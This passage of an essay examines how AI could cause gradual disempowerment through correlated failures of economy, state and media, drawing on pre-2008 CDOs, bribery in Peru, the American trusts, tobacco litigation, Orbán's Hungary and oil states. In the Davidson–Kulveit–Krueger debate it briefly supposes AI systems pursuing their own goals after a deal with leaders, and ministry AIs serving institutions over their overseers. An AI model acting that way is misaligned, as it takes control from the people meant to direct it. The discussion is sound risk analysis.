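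With perfect correlation, there is a 10% chance of 9 units of harm, so the expected harm is 0.9, two and a half times as much. If a fifth of each system's failures are shared, the expected harm is about 0.46.

If harm were proportional to the number of failures, the expected harm would be 0.3 however correlated the failures were. Correlation would still make the outcomes more extreme, because the failures would be concentrated in fewer periods. Anyone who particularly fears the worst outcome, for instance because a society might never recover from it, is in effect assuming that harm grows faster than the number of failures.

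For two systems, A and B, there is an exact rule. Let H_A and H_B be the harm when only one of them fails, and H_AB the harm when both do. Then

expected harm = P(A) × H_A + P(B) × H_B + P(A and B) × (H_AB − H_A − H_B).

Correlation affects only the last term, because it changes how often A and B fail together but not how often each fails. So it raises the expected harm if the two failures together do more harm than the sum of what each does alone, and lowers it if they do less.

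Correlated misalignment is especially dangerous only if the systems back each other up or their joint failure does more harm than their separate failures added together. Systems that fully back each other up meet the second condition in an extreme form, because each failure alone does no harm.

### Which premise fits the economy, the state and information

The premise that failures do more harm together than separately is plausible for many ordinary cases. When a company closes a factory, the state can pay benefits and retrain the workers. When a ministry wastes money, people with good jobs can manage without some of its services. If both happen in the same town, the workers lose their wages and get no help. If news coverage is also bad, voters elsewhere may never hear about the town.

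Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that societal systems will keep each other aligned through checks and balances, and reply that the links between these systems can also spread misalignment. But their claim that correlated failures are more dangerous partly depends on those checks working today. If the state, the market and the press didn't already correct each other's failures, there would be less reason to think that losing all of them at once is worse than losing them one by one.

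The systems are far from complete backups, though, because they do different jobs. A newspaper can't arrest a corrupt minister, and a court may not know there is anything to investigate. A repair often needs several institutions to do their jobs. For example, reporters expose a bribe, a court convicts the minister, and the next government changes the rules. If any of them fails, the repair fails. With three institutions that each fail 10% of the time, the repair fails 27.1% of the time if their failures are independent, and less often if they are correlated.

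Some failures of the state are also disastrous even if everything else is working. Kulveit and colleagues note that societies have confiscated property, revoked rights and committed genocide, and that such changes can take only a few years. Once a government starts killing its citizens, a misaligned economy may add relatively little harm. For failures this severe, the number of chances the state has to fail matters more than whether the economy fails at the same time.

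The idea that misalignment spreads is in some tension with the idea that correlation makes it worse. If a failure in one system always spread to the others, any failure would eventually leave all three misaligned. If each system had a 10% chance of an original failure, the chance of that outcome would be 27.1% if the original failures were independent and 10% if they always started together, so correlation would lower the risk.

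Correlated failures are most dangerous when people can contain one failure but not several at once, as happens when damage reduces their ability to make repairs. Many real failures are probably like this.

### Supposedly safe securities before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors put a lot of money into securities that were safe only if borrowers defaulted fairly independently of one another. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains how a bank could make such securities out of risky loans.

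Suppose a bank puts three bonds into a pool. Each bond has a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1. The bank sells three claims on the pool, called tranches, that promise $1 each but have different priorities. The junior tranche takes the first loss, so it fails if any bond defaults. The middle tranche fails if at least two do, and the senior tranche fails only if all three do. If defaults are independent, the tranches fail 27.1%, 2.8% and 0.1% of the time, as in the first column of the table above. The bank has turned three risky bonds into one claim that is riskier than any of the bonds and two that are safer.

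If the bonds are perfectly correlated, all three tranches fail 10% of the time. The pool still pays the same on average, but risk has moved from the junior tranche to the other two. Correlation therefore benefits the owner of the junior tranche and hurts the owner of the senior tranche.

Banks then repeated the process. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, is a pool of debts divided into tranches, and a "CDO-squared" is a CDO made from tranches of other CDOs. The share of CDOs, by value, that were backed by other structured securities rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

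Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds to see how sensitive these products were. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and the correlation between defaults in the same pool was 0.2. The middle tranche of each pool, which absorbed losses between 6% and 12%, earned the lowest investment-grade rating. When they combined the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and divided it the same way, the new middle tranche earned AAA, the highest rating.

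The researchers then raised the assumed correlation within each pool from 0.2 to 0.6. The expected payoff of the middle tranche of the CDO-squared fell by 25%, and its rating fell from AAA to C, close to the bottom of the scale. The senior tranches of the original pools also got lower ratings but kept nearly all their value, because they lost nothing until losses exceeded 12% of the pool. Errors in the assumed correlation were therefore most damaging after the second round of pooling.

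The ratings were also sensitive to errors in the estimated chance of default. With correlation held at 0.2, doubling each bond's chance of default halved the same middle tranche's expected payoff. An increase from 5% to 7.5% cut its rating from AAA to the lowest investment grade. Both kinds of error occurred in the real market. Borrowers were less creditworthy than before, and many pools combined mortgages from similar places and years, so a fall in house prices hit them together.

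By mid-2007 the United States had 37,000 structured securities rated AAA, the top rating. That year the rating agency Moody's downgraded 14% of the AAA tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and other consumer debt. Of the 30 AAA tranches of such CDOs that the investment bank Merrill Lynch issued in 2007, 27 were later downgraded to junk. An index of mortgage securities originally rated BBB fell from 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008.

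The rating agencies had a century of experience judging companies one at a time, a task that let them ignore correlation. To rate tranches, they had to estimate how often thousands of borrowers would default together, and large-scale lending to risky home buyers was too recent to provide much data. The market also expanded while economic growth was strong and defaults were few, so people had little reason to doubt the ratings.

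A similar problem arises for societies. Even if a country's courts, press and employers rarely failed together over fifty years, we could learn little from that record about a common cause that appeared only recently. Expert judgement might not help either. *A critique of The Precipice* argues that there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead, and that experts on unprecedented risks get almost no feedback on whether they were right. If we underestimate the correlation, a set of institutions could look a hundred times safer than it is.

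A CDO tranche either pays or doesn't, and its owner can't repair the underlying mortgages. People can repair institutions, so societies should be more robust than a CDO as long as enough of the institutions involved in repair survive.

### Bribes in Peru

In Peru in the 1990s, Vladimiro Montesinos tried to disable several checks on the government at the same time. He ran the secret police for President Alberto Fujimori and bribed judges, politicians and the owners of television channels. He made many of them sign contracts and receipts, and secretly filmed the meetings so that he could threaten anyone who turned on him. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare what he paid them, mostly between 1998 and 2000.

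| Whom he bribed | Approximate total per month | What he needed to control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opposition politicians | Under $300,000 | A majority in Congress |
| Judges | $250,000 | A majority of the Supreme Court, and friendly judges in sensitive cases |
| Television owners | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

The figure for judges is partly a guess, because many of their receipts are missing. But the difference is so large that it would remain even if that figure were far off. The most popular channel alone received $1.5 million a month, five times as much as all the opposition politicians together.

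McMillan and Zoido attribute much of this to the number of people Montesinos had to bribe. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so it needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change parties and five more to stay and inform for him. The other 52 could not stop him even if they all stayed honest. Since he could choose among many corruptible politicians, none of them could demand much. The large television channels had much more bargaining power, because any of them that refused could expose him by itself.

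Each channel was a backup for the others. If each of Peru's seven private channels had a 90% chance of accepting a bribe and they decided independently, there would be a 52% chance that at least one refused. If they all accepted or refused for the same reason, the chance would be only 10%. The channels probably did share reasons to accept. The main channels were heavily in debt, which may have made their owners more willing to accept bribes, and the government became the country's biggest advertiser.

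Montesinos also used the checks he controlled against the others. In 1997 Baruch Ivcher, the main owner of Channel 2, who later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe, broadcast investigations into the secret police. The government revoked his Peruvian citizenship, so he could no longer legally own a channel. A compliant judge then gave control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. Judges on the election board let Fujimori run for a third term despite the constitution's limit, and channels under Montesinos's control ignored a press conference by an opposition candidate.

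McMillan and Zoido conclude that the checks reinforce each other. They express this as a condition on what control was worth to Montesinos:

V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) + V(0, 1).

The first number in each bracket is 1 if he controls the media, and the second is 1 if he controls the courts. Controlling both was worth more to him than the combined value of controlling each alone. If his gain roughly measures the public's loss, this is the condition under which correlation raises expected harm.

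They also argue that the media mattered more than the courts, because Montesinos would have gained something by controlling only the media but nothing by controlling only the courts. Suppose controlling only the media was worth 2 to him, only the courts 0, and both 5. If he had a 10% chance of capturing each, the expected harm, measured by his gain, would be 0.23 if the captures were independent and 0.5 if they always happened together.

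#### The channel he didn't buy

Montesinos bribed every private channel except Channel N, a cable station that had tens of thousands of viewers and that most Peruvians couldn't afford. It belonged to El Comercio, a financially healthy newspaper company that one family had controlled for a century. Montesinos may have thought the channel too small to matter, or its owners may have cared too much about their reputation to take a bribe.

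On September 14, 2000, an opposition congressman played a leaked video at a press conference. It showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 a month to switch sides. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down, but Channel N showed the tape over and over. The other channels then began to broadcast it, perhaps because too many people had already seen or heard about it. The government collapsed, Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax, and the police later arrested Montesinos in Venezuela.

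McMillan and Zoido think television had this effect because people learned from it what other people knew. Many Peruvians already suspected that the government was corrupt, but protesting alone is dangerous and usually useless. When everyone has seen the same tape and knows that everyone else has too, each person has more reason to expect others to act.

This is good evidence that one independent outlet can matter a great deal when almost everything else has failed, but weaker evidence that the media are ten times as important as Congress or the courts. Television owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars a month wouldn't have tempted them, and their prices also reflected their bargaining power.

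Channel N didn't bring down the government by itself either. Independent newspapers and magazines, read mostly by educated and affluent people, had criticised Fujimori for years, but he stayed in power. Then, in September 2000, somebody leaked the tape, an honest politician was willing to show it, and a channel was willing to keep broadcasting it. If any of the three had been missing, the government might have lasted longer.

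## What has stopped such loops, and whether it would do so again

An economy, a state and an information system can correct one another's faults as well as spread them. Honest courts make it riskier to bribe a broadcaster, and an independent broadcaster makes it riskier to corrupt a court. In response to "Gradual Disempowerment", Tom Davidson, the Forethought researcher who doubts that people would lose control of culture, asked why the three systems wouldn't keep one another serving people fairly well if they started out that way and each strongly affected the others.

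David Krueger, a co-author, agreed that culture and the economy are tightly coupled, but thought they could easily go wrong together. Davidson replied that he didn't think a good outcome was guaranteed, but he expected that people would have strong reasons to hold on to power and that AI advice would help them do it.

The links between the economy, politics and information don't by themselves determine whether misalignment grows, because a reinforcing loop amplifies improvements as readily as failures. The outcome also depends on the direction of outside pressure and on whether any link counteracts changes instead of reinforcing them. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore relies on their claim that AI pushes all three systems in the same direction by making people less necessary to each.

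### Who would still hold power

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that states would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they didn't need. Most people could lose their influence this way, but somebody would still own the companies and run the governments. Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power over everyone else.

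He finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose power too, if their AI systems told them the truth and did what they asked. There are few enough of them to negotiate. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He adds that a slow loss of power would give people time to understand it and respond.

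Jan Kulveit disagreed, replying that the person nominally in charge of a large institution, such as a state or a corporation, often serves it more than they steer it. He expects a ministry's AI systems to serve the ministry's interests rather than the minister's. People would then approve whatever the systems proposed. If the US government's AI systems instead answered personally to the president, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects officials and citizens to fight that.

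Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals. Krueger answered that some might see it coming and accept it. A leader might take a deal that offers a hundred years of wealth and power, after which the AI pursues its own goals. Each leader who takes such a deal puts pressure on the others, because those who refuse may fall behind before the hundred years are up. Even leaders who want to cooperate have to agree on how to divide the gains, and there may be no obvious way to do it.

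For most people, this dispute matters less than it seems to. A citizen whose vote and work no longer count is disempowered whether the decisions come from twelve executives or from ministries that nobody controls. The dispute matters more for whether the loss is permanent, since a ruling group can split or change its mind.

The two sides also disagree about income. Davidson expects people to live off capital, with AI investing it for them. Kulveit pointed out that property and taxes both depend on a state that enforces them. Davidson said this is already true, but another defender of the paper noted that people who lose their savings today can go back to work, while a pensioner who loses a pension may go hungry.

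### Resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, from August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include only feedback that makes things worse. He thinks it unlikely that people would look on while society slid towards catastrophe, as they do in these scenarios, because people have repeatedly organised against disruptive technologies. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s.

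Jedlička expects AI to divide people into blocs. People whose livelihoods depend on AI companies would defend them, and people who had lost jobs or autonomy would organise against them. Many of the opponents would be skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than workers displaced in the past. Fear of advanced AI could also change politics before such AI exists, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". This change could redirect or even prevent the development that people feared.

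Kulveit and colleagues discuss checks and balances, and Duvenaud expects AI to help people coordinate. But they say little about revolt, and mostly assume that AI would help the security forces contain it.

Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong resistance would be, and his examples ended differently. The Luddites lost. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent thousands of soldiers, and mill owners could replace the workers with the machines they were protesting against. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that limits how studios can use AI, partly because the studios still needed their scripts.

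If that difference is typical, resistance works well against such loops only for people whom somebody still needs. Three loops that ended or weakened can help test this.

### The American trusts

By about 1880, Standard Oil refined roughly 90% of American oil, helped by secret railway discounts that its competitors couldn't get. Large companies also had political influence. State legislatures chose US senators until 1913, so a company with influence over state legislators could help choose a senator. For the 1896 presidential election, the Republican organiser Mark Hanna asked banks for 0.25% of their capital, and Standard Oil gave $250,000. The Republican candidate, William McKinley, heavily outspent his opponent and won.

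The press did much of the early damage to this arrangement. From 1902, *McClure's*, a cheap magazine with several hundred thousand buyers, ran Ida Tarbell's history of Standard Oil. Tarbell's father had been one of the independent oil producers the company squeezed. In 1905 an investigation in New York revealed that life insurance companies had given policyholders' money to Republican campaigns, including Theodore Roosevelt's. Congress banned corporate contributions to federal campaigns in January 1907. The government had sued Standard Oil in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that broke it into 34 companies.

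These reforms weakened the loop rather than breaking it. The 1907 law created no agency to enforce the ban, and executives could still give their own money. John D. Rockefeller, Standard Oil's founder, became richer after the breakup because shares in the new companies rose. Still, because of the ban, companies today can't give their own money directly to federal candidates.

Reform relied on people as readers, who paid for the magazines, as voters, who elected the reformers, and as workers. When about 140,000 Pennsylvania coal miners went on strike in 1902, cities faced a winter without fuel, and Roosevelt pressed the mine owners into arbitration instead of sending soldiers to break the strike. But rival businesses, such as independent refiners, also wanted Standard Oil weakened, and they would have wanted that even if the miners had been easy to replace.

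In the same years, Southern states took the vote away from most Black men, although landowners needed their labour as much as ever. The 1907 ban is named after Benjamin Tillman, a senator who had led that effort in South Carolina. People can be treated terribly even when an economy depends completely on them, if they can't withhold what it needs.

### Cigarettes

In December 1953, with research linking smoking to lung cancer in the news, the heads of the main American cigarette companies met in New York. The next month they published a statement in more than 400 newspapers, questioning the evidence and promising to fund research. For the next four decades the industry advertised heavily, lobbied hard and paid for science that emphasised doubt. The 1965 law that required warnings on cigarette packets also stopped states from requiring stronger ones. By 1994 smokers and their families had filed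 more than 800 lawsuits, and the industry hadn't paid any damages.

The industry could frighten the press as well. In 1995 the television network CBS held back an interview with Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, because its lawyers feared a ruinous lawsuit. CBS broadcast the full interview only after a newspaper had published Wigand's testimony.

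In 1994, thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's internal documents reached the public, copied by Merrell Williams, a paralegal whose job had been to sort them. The same year, Mississippi's attorney general sued the tobacco industry for what the state had spent on treating poor smokers. Jurors had often blamed smokers for choosing to smoke, but this defence worked less well against a state, which had made no such choice. Other states followed, often with private lawyers who worked for a share of the winnings.

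In 1998 the tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years; the other four states had already settled. The companies also accepted limits on advertising, closed their joint research and lobbying bodies, and made internal files public. By then the share of American adults who smoked had fallen from 42% in 1965 to about 24%, so the settlement came late in the process. It also gave the states an interest in the industry's survival, since the payments depend on cigarette sales.

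The states sued the tobacco companies because treating sick smokers cost them money, under a public health programme that elected politicians had created. If the government had never promised to treat poor people, the states would have had no such costs to recover. Their need for smokers' work was not the reason they sued, and no strike forced the companies to settle.

However, the case depended on the industry's own staff. Cigarette companies needed chemists and paralegals, and two of these employees gave the public its best evidence. AI models now sort legal documents, and they are much less likely than human staff to leak them.

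### Hungary after 2010

Hungary under Viktor Orbán came closer than either American case to a loop through all three systems. Orbán and his party, Fidesz, governed for sixteen years from 2010, with a two-thirds majority in parliament for most of that time.

Businessmen close to Orbán grew rich on public contracts. Hvylya's *FT investigation exposes how just 13 Orban associates captured Hungary's public tenders* reports that the Financial Times analysed almost 350,000 contracts and found that companies belonging to 13 associates won 14% of the money awarded in state tenders, up from 1% in the five years before Orbán took power. Much of the money came from the EU, which supplied an estimated €3.2 billion to €5.5 billion of it between 2011 and 2023, according to Telex's *EU taxpayers may have supported 13 leading oligarchs of Orbán regime* (2025). Competition for the contracts also seems to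 have fallen. CRCB, a Budapest centre that studies corruption, found that there was only one bidder for 39% of the contracts Orbán's affiliates won in 2022 and for 71% of those they won in 2025.

Some of the country's wealth went into media. The investigative reporter Szabolcs Panyi told CNN that state-owned banks gave Orbán's allies cheap or even free loans to buy news outlets. State bodies withdrew advertising from critical outlets, and after the national lottery stopped advertising on the radio station Klubradio, private companies took that as a signal and stopped too. In 2018 allied businesspeople donated dozens of outlets to a single foundation, KESMA, which now has more than 470, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Hungary's media battlefield ahead of the 2026 election*.

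Szeidl and Szucs (2021), in *Media Capture through Favor Exchange*, measured favours in both directions between government and media. They looked at moments when a media company changed hands or its relations with the government changed, because a sudden shift in advertising then is unlikely to reflect the market. The government gave connected media large advertising favours, and connected media gave the government gentler coverage of corruption. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that state-owned firms favoured connected media in their advertising under right-wing governments but not under left-wing ones. Few studies measure two links of a loop in the same country. We can't tell from this one how many votes the gentler coverage won the government.

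Orbán also rewrote the election rules. Rural constituencies had as few as 30,000 voters and urban ones up to 90,000, as Scheppele (2026) explains in *How Viktor Orbán Loses*. This gave a party that swept the countryside a far larger share of seats than of votes. Village mayors, almost all loyal to Fidesz, bought votes and threatened to withhold state benefits from people who might vote for another party.

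#### The election of April 2026

On April 12, 2026, Orbán lost to Péter Magyar's Tisza, a party that had been a serious force for only two years. Tisza won 55.8% of the domestic party-list vote and 141 of 199 seats, according to Political Capital's *Why state sponsored disinformation can fail*. That was more than the 133 seats it needed to change the constitution. Tisza's victory was inflated by the same electoral rules that had inflated Orbán's earlier ones.

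In ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), international observers concluded that the playing field was not level. Public broadcasters favoured the ruling party, which also misused state resources. But candidates could campaign freely, and voting went well at 99% of the polling stations the observers rated. Turnout was a record 79.6%. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, notes that observers increasingly called Orbán's Hungary an "electoral autocracy", a system where the governing party has entrenched advantages but voters can still remove it, as they could in Hungary.

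Researchers can't say how much each cause contributed, but the economy probably mattered a great deal. The Centre for European Reform's *After the election* (2026) points out that growth had almost stopped, but also warns against drawing sweeping lessons from one country. Political Capital, a Hungarian research institute, argues that propaganda could no longer override what people experienced in hospitals and shops. Fidesz campaigned mainly on the danger of being drawn into the war in Ukraine, yet the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026.

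For years many voters who disliked Fidesz had assumed it would win anyway, which discouraged challengers and helped it win. This small loop broke in 2024, when Tisza took about 30% of the vote in the European elections three months after it formed. Magyar had spent twenty years in Fidesz, so he knew how the system worked. Denied airtime, he spoke in six or eight villages on some days. Scheppele thinks the growing crowds showed people how many others wanted change, much as the leaked tape did in Peru.

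Magyar's opponents controlled over 80% of the media, according to Reuters Institute's *Hungary* (2026), and opposition politicians got less than 5% of the airtime on public television's main news programme. Independent outlets survived largely on their readers' money. Hungarians can assign 1% of their income tax to a civic group. After the government proposed a law against foreign-funded organisations, the news site Telex and the YouTube channel Partizán received more of this money than any other group. Review of Democracy's *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* (2026) credits such outlets with doing the job that public broadcasters should have done.

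It also helped that two companies outside Hungary, Meta and Google, stopped carrying political advertising in the EU in October 2025. Fidesz and its allies had paid for 87% of the political advertising on the companies' platforms in Hungary. Fidesz's use of AI didn't make up for the loss. A company run by a Fidesz ally made AI-generated videos attacking Magyar that drew an estimated 650 million views on YouTube and Facebook, but Political Capital found that Fidesz's AI campaign, though it reached a great many people, mainly reinforced their existing political views.

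Control of information may even have hurt Orbán. Political Capital argues that Fidesz came to believe its own claims about a weak opposition because friendly pollsters kept reassuring it. A government that controls the sources that would bring it bad news also loses a way to correct its mistakes. The models of spreading misalignment leave out this balancing effect.

#### What happened next

The loop then ran in reverse. Within weeks the most popular television channel, TV2, had sacked its news director and dropped its main news programme, according to Reuters' *Orban's media empire crumbles after Hungary election defeat* (2026). Magyar promised to stop the large flow of state advertising to KESMA, whose publishing company, Mediaworks, had relied heavily on that money. Átlátszó's *Propaganda machine* reports mass layoffs across the pro-Fidesz media. One expert estimated in Columbia Journalism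 Review's *Hungary Got a Fresh Start. Will Its Media?* that only about half a dozen right-wing news outlets could break even in a competitive market. Gyula Balásy, whose firms had won government advertising contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, denied wrongdoing but offered to give his companies to the state, according to Newstream's *Orbánovi muži zkrotli. Jeden z nich chce státu bezplatně předat mediální impérium*.

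So the dependence that had held the system together also made it fragile. This gives Davidson's view some support, because strong links spread the repair quickly once it started. It also fits Krueger's view, since the same links had spread the damage for sixteen years.

The new government has a lot of power to continue the repair. It set up an office to recover public assets, and in October police arrested György Matolcsy, the central bank's former governor, on suspicion of fraud, according to Associated Press' *Hungary's Magyar vows accountability for Orbán era while holding firm on migration* (2026). The EU agreed to release about $18.4 billion that it had frozen over concerns about corruption and the rule of law. Magyar also proposed an annual tax of 1% on net wealth above $3.1 million. Parliament limited prime ministers to two terms and abolished foundations that had received €5 billion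 to €9 billion in public assets, according to Fakti's *Operation Purgatory against Orbans mafia system* (2026).

Magyar does all this with the kind of majority that Orbán used to build the system. ČT24's *Magyarova očista přináší první výsledky, ale i nové otázky*, a Czech review of his first six months, describes doubts about whether his government is itself overstepping the rule of law. The tone of public television changed overnight, even before he took office. Its editors, who had obeyed the last government, may have welcomed the freedom or may have been obeying the next one.

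Voters ended this loop without having to threaten to stop working. But taxpayers and donors kept independent reporting going, and a former member of the ruling party led the campaign. ODIHR heard credible reports of pressure on Roma and other vulnerable voters through public jobs and social services. If most people lived on state payments in a future with AI, a government could try such pressure on nearly everyone. In Hungary it failed in much of the countryside, which is encouraging, though most voters there had other income.

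### Whether AI removes the brake

The three cases relied on different people.

| Case | What weakened the loop | People it relied on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusts | Press investigations, a ban on corporate contributions, a court-ordered breakup | Voters, magazine readers, striking workers, rival businesses |
| Cigarettes | Leaked documents and lawsuits by the states | Employees who leaked, scientists, lawyers, elected officials |
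| Hungary | An election during a weak economy | Voters, donors to independent media, a party insider |

The strongest version of the claim that AI removes the brake is that powerful institutions give way only when they need people's work. These cases don't support that. Strikes mattered in only one of them, while elections mattered in all three, and a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Politicians still court pensioners, for example, though few employers need them. But pensioners live in countries that depend on other people's work, and those workers expect to retire one day.

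The cases better support the weaker claim that corrections need people who can pay for independent reporting and lawyers, which most people do out of their wages. Corrections also often need someone inside the institution to talk. Williams, Wigand and Magyar all turned against organisations they had worked for, and in Peru somebody leaked the tape. An organisation that runs on AI has fewer people who could do this. But AI also makes it cheaper for outsiders to search hundreds of thousands of public contracts, so investigators might need fewer leaks.

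None of these cases shows what happens if the losing side refuses to leave office. Orbán readily conceded, according to Review of Democracy's *The Defeat of Viktor Orbán's Mafia State* (2026). A leader who considers ignoring an election result has to wonder whether soldiers and police will obey, and that doubt protects elections even when nobody mentions it. Automated forces could remove that doubt. This may be the most important way AI could weaken the brake, and history offers little evidence about it.

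Correction was also slow, taking about 30 years for Standard Oil, 45 for the cigarette companies and 16 for Orbán. Davidson's point that people can respond as problems emerge is reassuring only if AI leaves them that much time or also speeds up their response.

Hungary also had outside help. EU money had helped sustain the loop, but in 2021 the EU began to withhold it. If AI weakened people's position in every country at once, no outsider would be better placed to help. Jedlička doubts that AI will weaken people everywhere at once, because Europe, China and the United States have such different institutions that AI will spread through them at different speeds and in different ways.

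These three loops are also not a fair sample, since people remember them partly because they ended. Southern landowners regained control after the Civil War and kept it well into the twentieth century. Jedlička himself warns of survivorship bias. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but that doesn't guarantee they will escape AI that is cleverer than they are.

#### How kings lost power

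Votes are a formal power, and people can keep a formal power after it stops giving them real influence. Kulveit gives the example of the British monarch, in whose name His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects taxes, as its predecessors did in the thirteenth century, but who no longer has much say over the money. Kulveit argues that presidents and chief executives could end up in the same position. The argument might apply even better to voters, who have less control over the state to begin with.

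One reader replied that kings lost power by force rather than through a subtle drift. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Later British kings peacefully gave up most of their remaining power, but they had seen revolutions in America and France. On this reading, the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries, after which others surrendered without a fight. Another reader argued that medieval kings had always had less power than their titles suggested. Lords tolerated a king because he settled their disputes, and they had less reason to do so once he began to gain real power.

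The bloodshed supports Davidson and Jedlička's view, because it suggests that powerful people notice when they are losing and fight back. But the kings' defeats also fit the idea of implicit alignment. Charles I recalled Parliament in 1640 because he couldn't pay for a war against the Scots without it. A king with robot soldiers and an income from machines could have continued to rule without Parliament.

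Writers may also have played a part. The reader who stressed the bloodshed suggested that aristocrats read Voltaire because few royalists were as witty, and that some of these aristocrats came to agree with him. An AI model could write witty flattery for any ruler, but it could also write witty criticism for the ruler's opponents, even if they had only a hundredth of the money.

### Public backlash against AI

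Jedlička thinks resistance to AI has already begun. He lists hunger strikes against the development of advanced AI, attempts to sabotage models by poisoning their training data, and strikes over AI in the creative industries. These protests are too small to stop AI from spreading, as he acknowledges, but discontent is much more widespread. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In Hungary, 90% of people considered manipulative AI content in politics unacceptable, according to Political Capital.

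Discontent has started to affect politics. One sign is the US Senate's 99–1 vote against blocking state AI laws. Another may be the poor record of AI and crypto super PACs in close races in 2026, although most of their advertisements didn't mention AI, so their defeats don't show that voters were punishing the AI industry.

Opposition may be most effective against data centres, which most Americans don't want in their area. An AI company might not need a town's workers, but it needs land, electricity and planning permission. This gives residents some leverage that doesn't depend on their jobs, though the company can often build elsewhere.

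Backlash could also provoke its own opposition. Jedlička describes a study in which children formed strong bonds within days with home robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. People who grow up attached to AI may defend it against those who want to restrict it. Backlash may also depend more on whom people blame for losing their jobs than on the real cause. Opposition to AI could grow faster than the harm if companies blame AI for layoffs that had other causes, and more slowly if people blame immigrants or trade for jobs lost to AI.

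Timing may be the hardest problem for displaced workers. They have leverage before AI can do their jobs, but most of them haven't lost anything yet. By the time they have a grievance, they have much less leverage. Hollywood's writers were able to strike while studios still needed them because they saw the threat early and already had a union, which most office workers don't.

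## Remedies that shift the burden and remedies that cut the links

While employers and governments still need them, people could ask for one system to repair the damage done by another, for example by having the state support workers whom companies replace. They could also try to weaken the links through which failures spread between systems, such as corporate spending on elections. Repairs can leave people dangerously dependent on the system that provides them, and weaker links can block repairs as well as failures.

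### Three ways to shift the burden

Burden shifting means repairing one system by giving its task to another, whose failure then matters more. Kulveit and colleagues give three cases.

If AI takes over most paid work and the state supports people with taxes on AI, the government will no longer need its citizens' taxes, but they will need its money. Citizens then have less leverage over the state, which has more over them. Hungarian mayors used this kind of leverage when they threatened to withhold benefits from opposition voters, a threat that could frighten only people who received benefits.

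Suppose that over some period people have a 10% chance of losing their wages and, independently, a 10% chance that the state refuses to support them. Their chance of losing both is 1%. If nobody earns wages, their chance of having neither rises to 10%. Redistribution is still far better than leaving people without wages or state support, but a country that relies on it needs a more trustworthy state than it did when people earned wages.

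In the second case, the state protects people from manipulative AI content. Officials then have to decide what counts as manipulative, and a government could apply that label to its critics' videos.

The third case is direct democracy, in which citizens could vote on more laws themselves so that companies couldn't get their way by lobbying a few legislators. But if a company's chatbot moved one voter in fifty from yes to no, it could defeat a law with 51% support. Kulveit and colleagues think it is unclear whether direct democracy would give citizens more of what they want in the long run.

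Redistribution has by far the most evidence, because many governments already get much of their money from oil instead of their citizens' work.

### What oil money does to governments

Political scientists call a government that lives largely off resource income a rentier state. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scoring democracy from 0 to 10. He allowed for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and each country's score five years earlier. Each percentage point of national income that came from oil exports lowered the score by about 0.035. In Nigeria, where oil exports were worth about 45% of national income, that adds up to a drop of roughly 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports didn't, perhaps because farming employs more people and brings governments less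 money.

Oil did more damage in poor countries. According to the model, a new field that exports $10 billion of oil a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

The burden-shifting argument depends on governments answering to the people they tax. Ross tested this by controlling for the share of government revenue that came from taxes on goods, services, income, profits and capital gains. Countries with a higher share were more democratic, and the estimated effect of oil on democracy shrank by 17%, so taxpayers' loss of leverage may explain about a sixth of that effect. The test is crude, but it suggests that much of the effect comes through other routes, such as spending on patronage or security forces.

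Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when the analysis compared each country only with itself at other times, which is an important weakness. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used this kind of comparison, with data going back to 1800, to argue that there was no oil curse. Among the 53 resource-reliant countries they examined, they found only eight where democracy seemed to fall as resource wealth rose.

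Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced economically significant amounts of oil before 1918, and until the 1970s a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 those without much oil did so more than twice as often.

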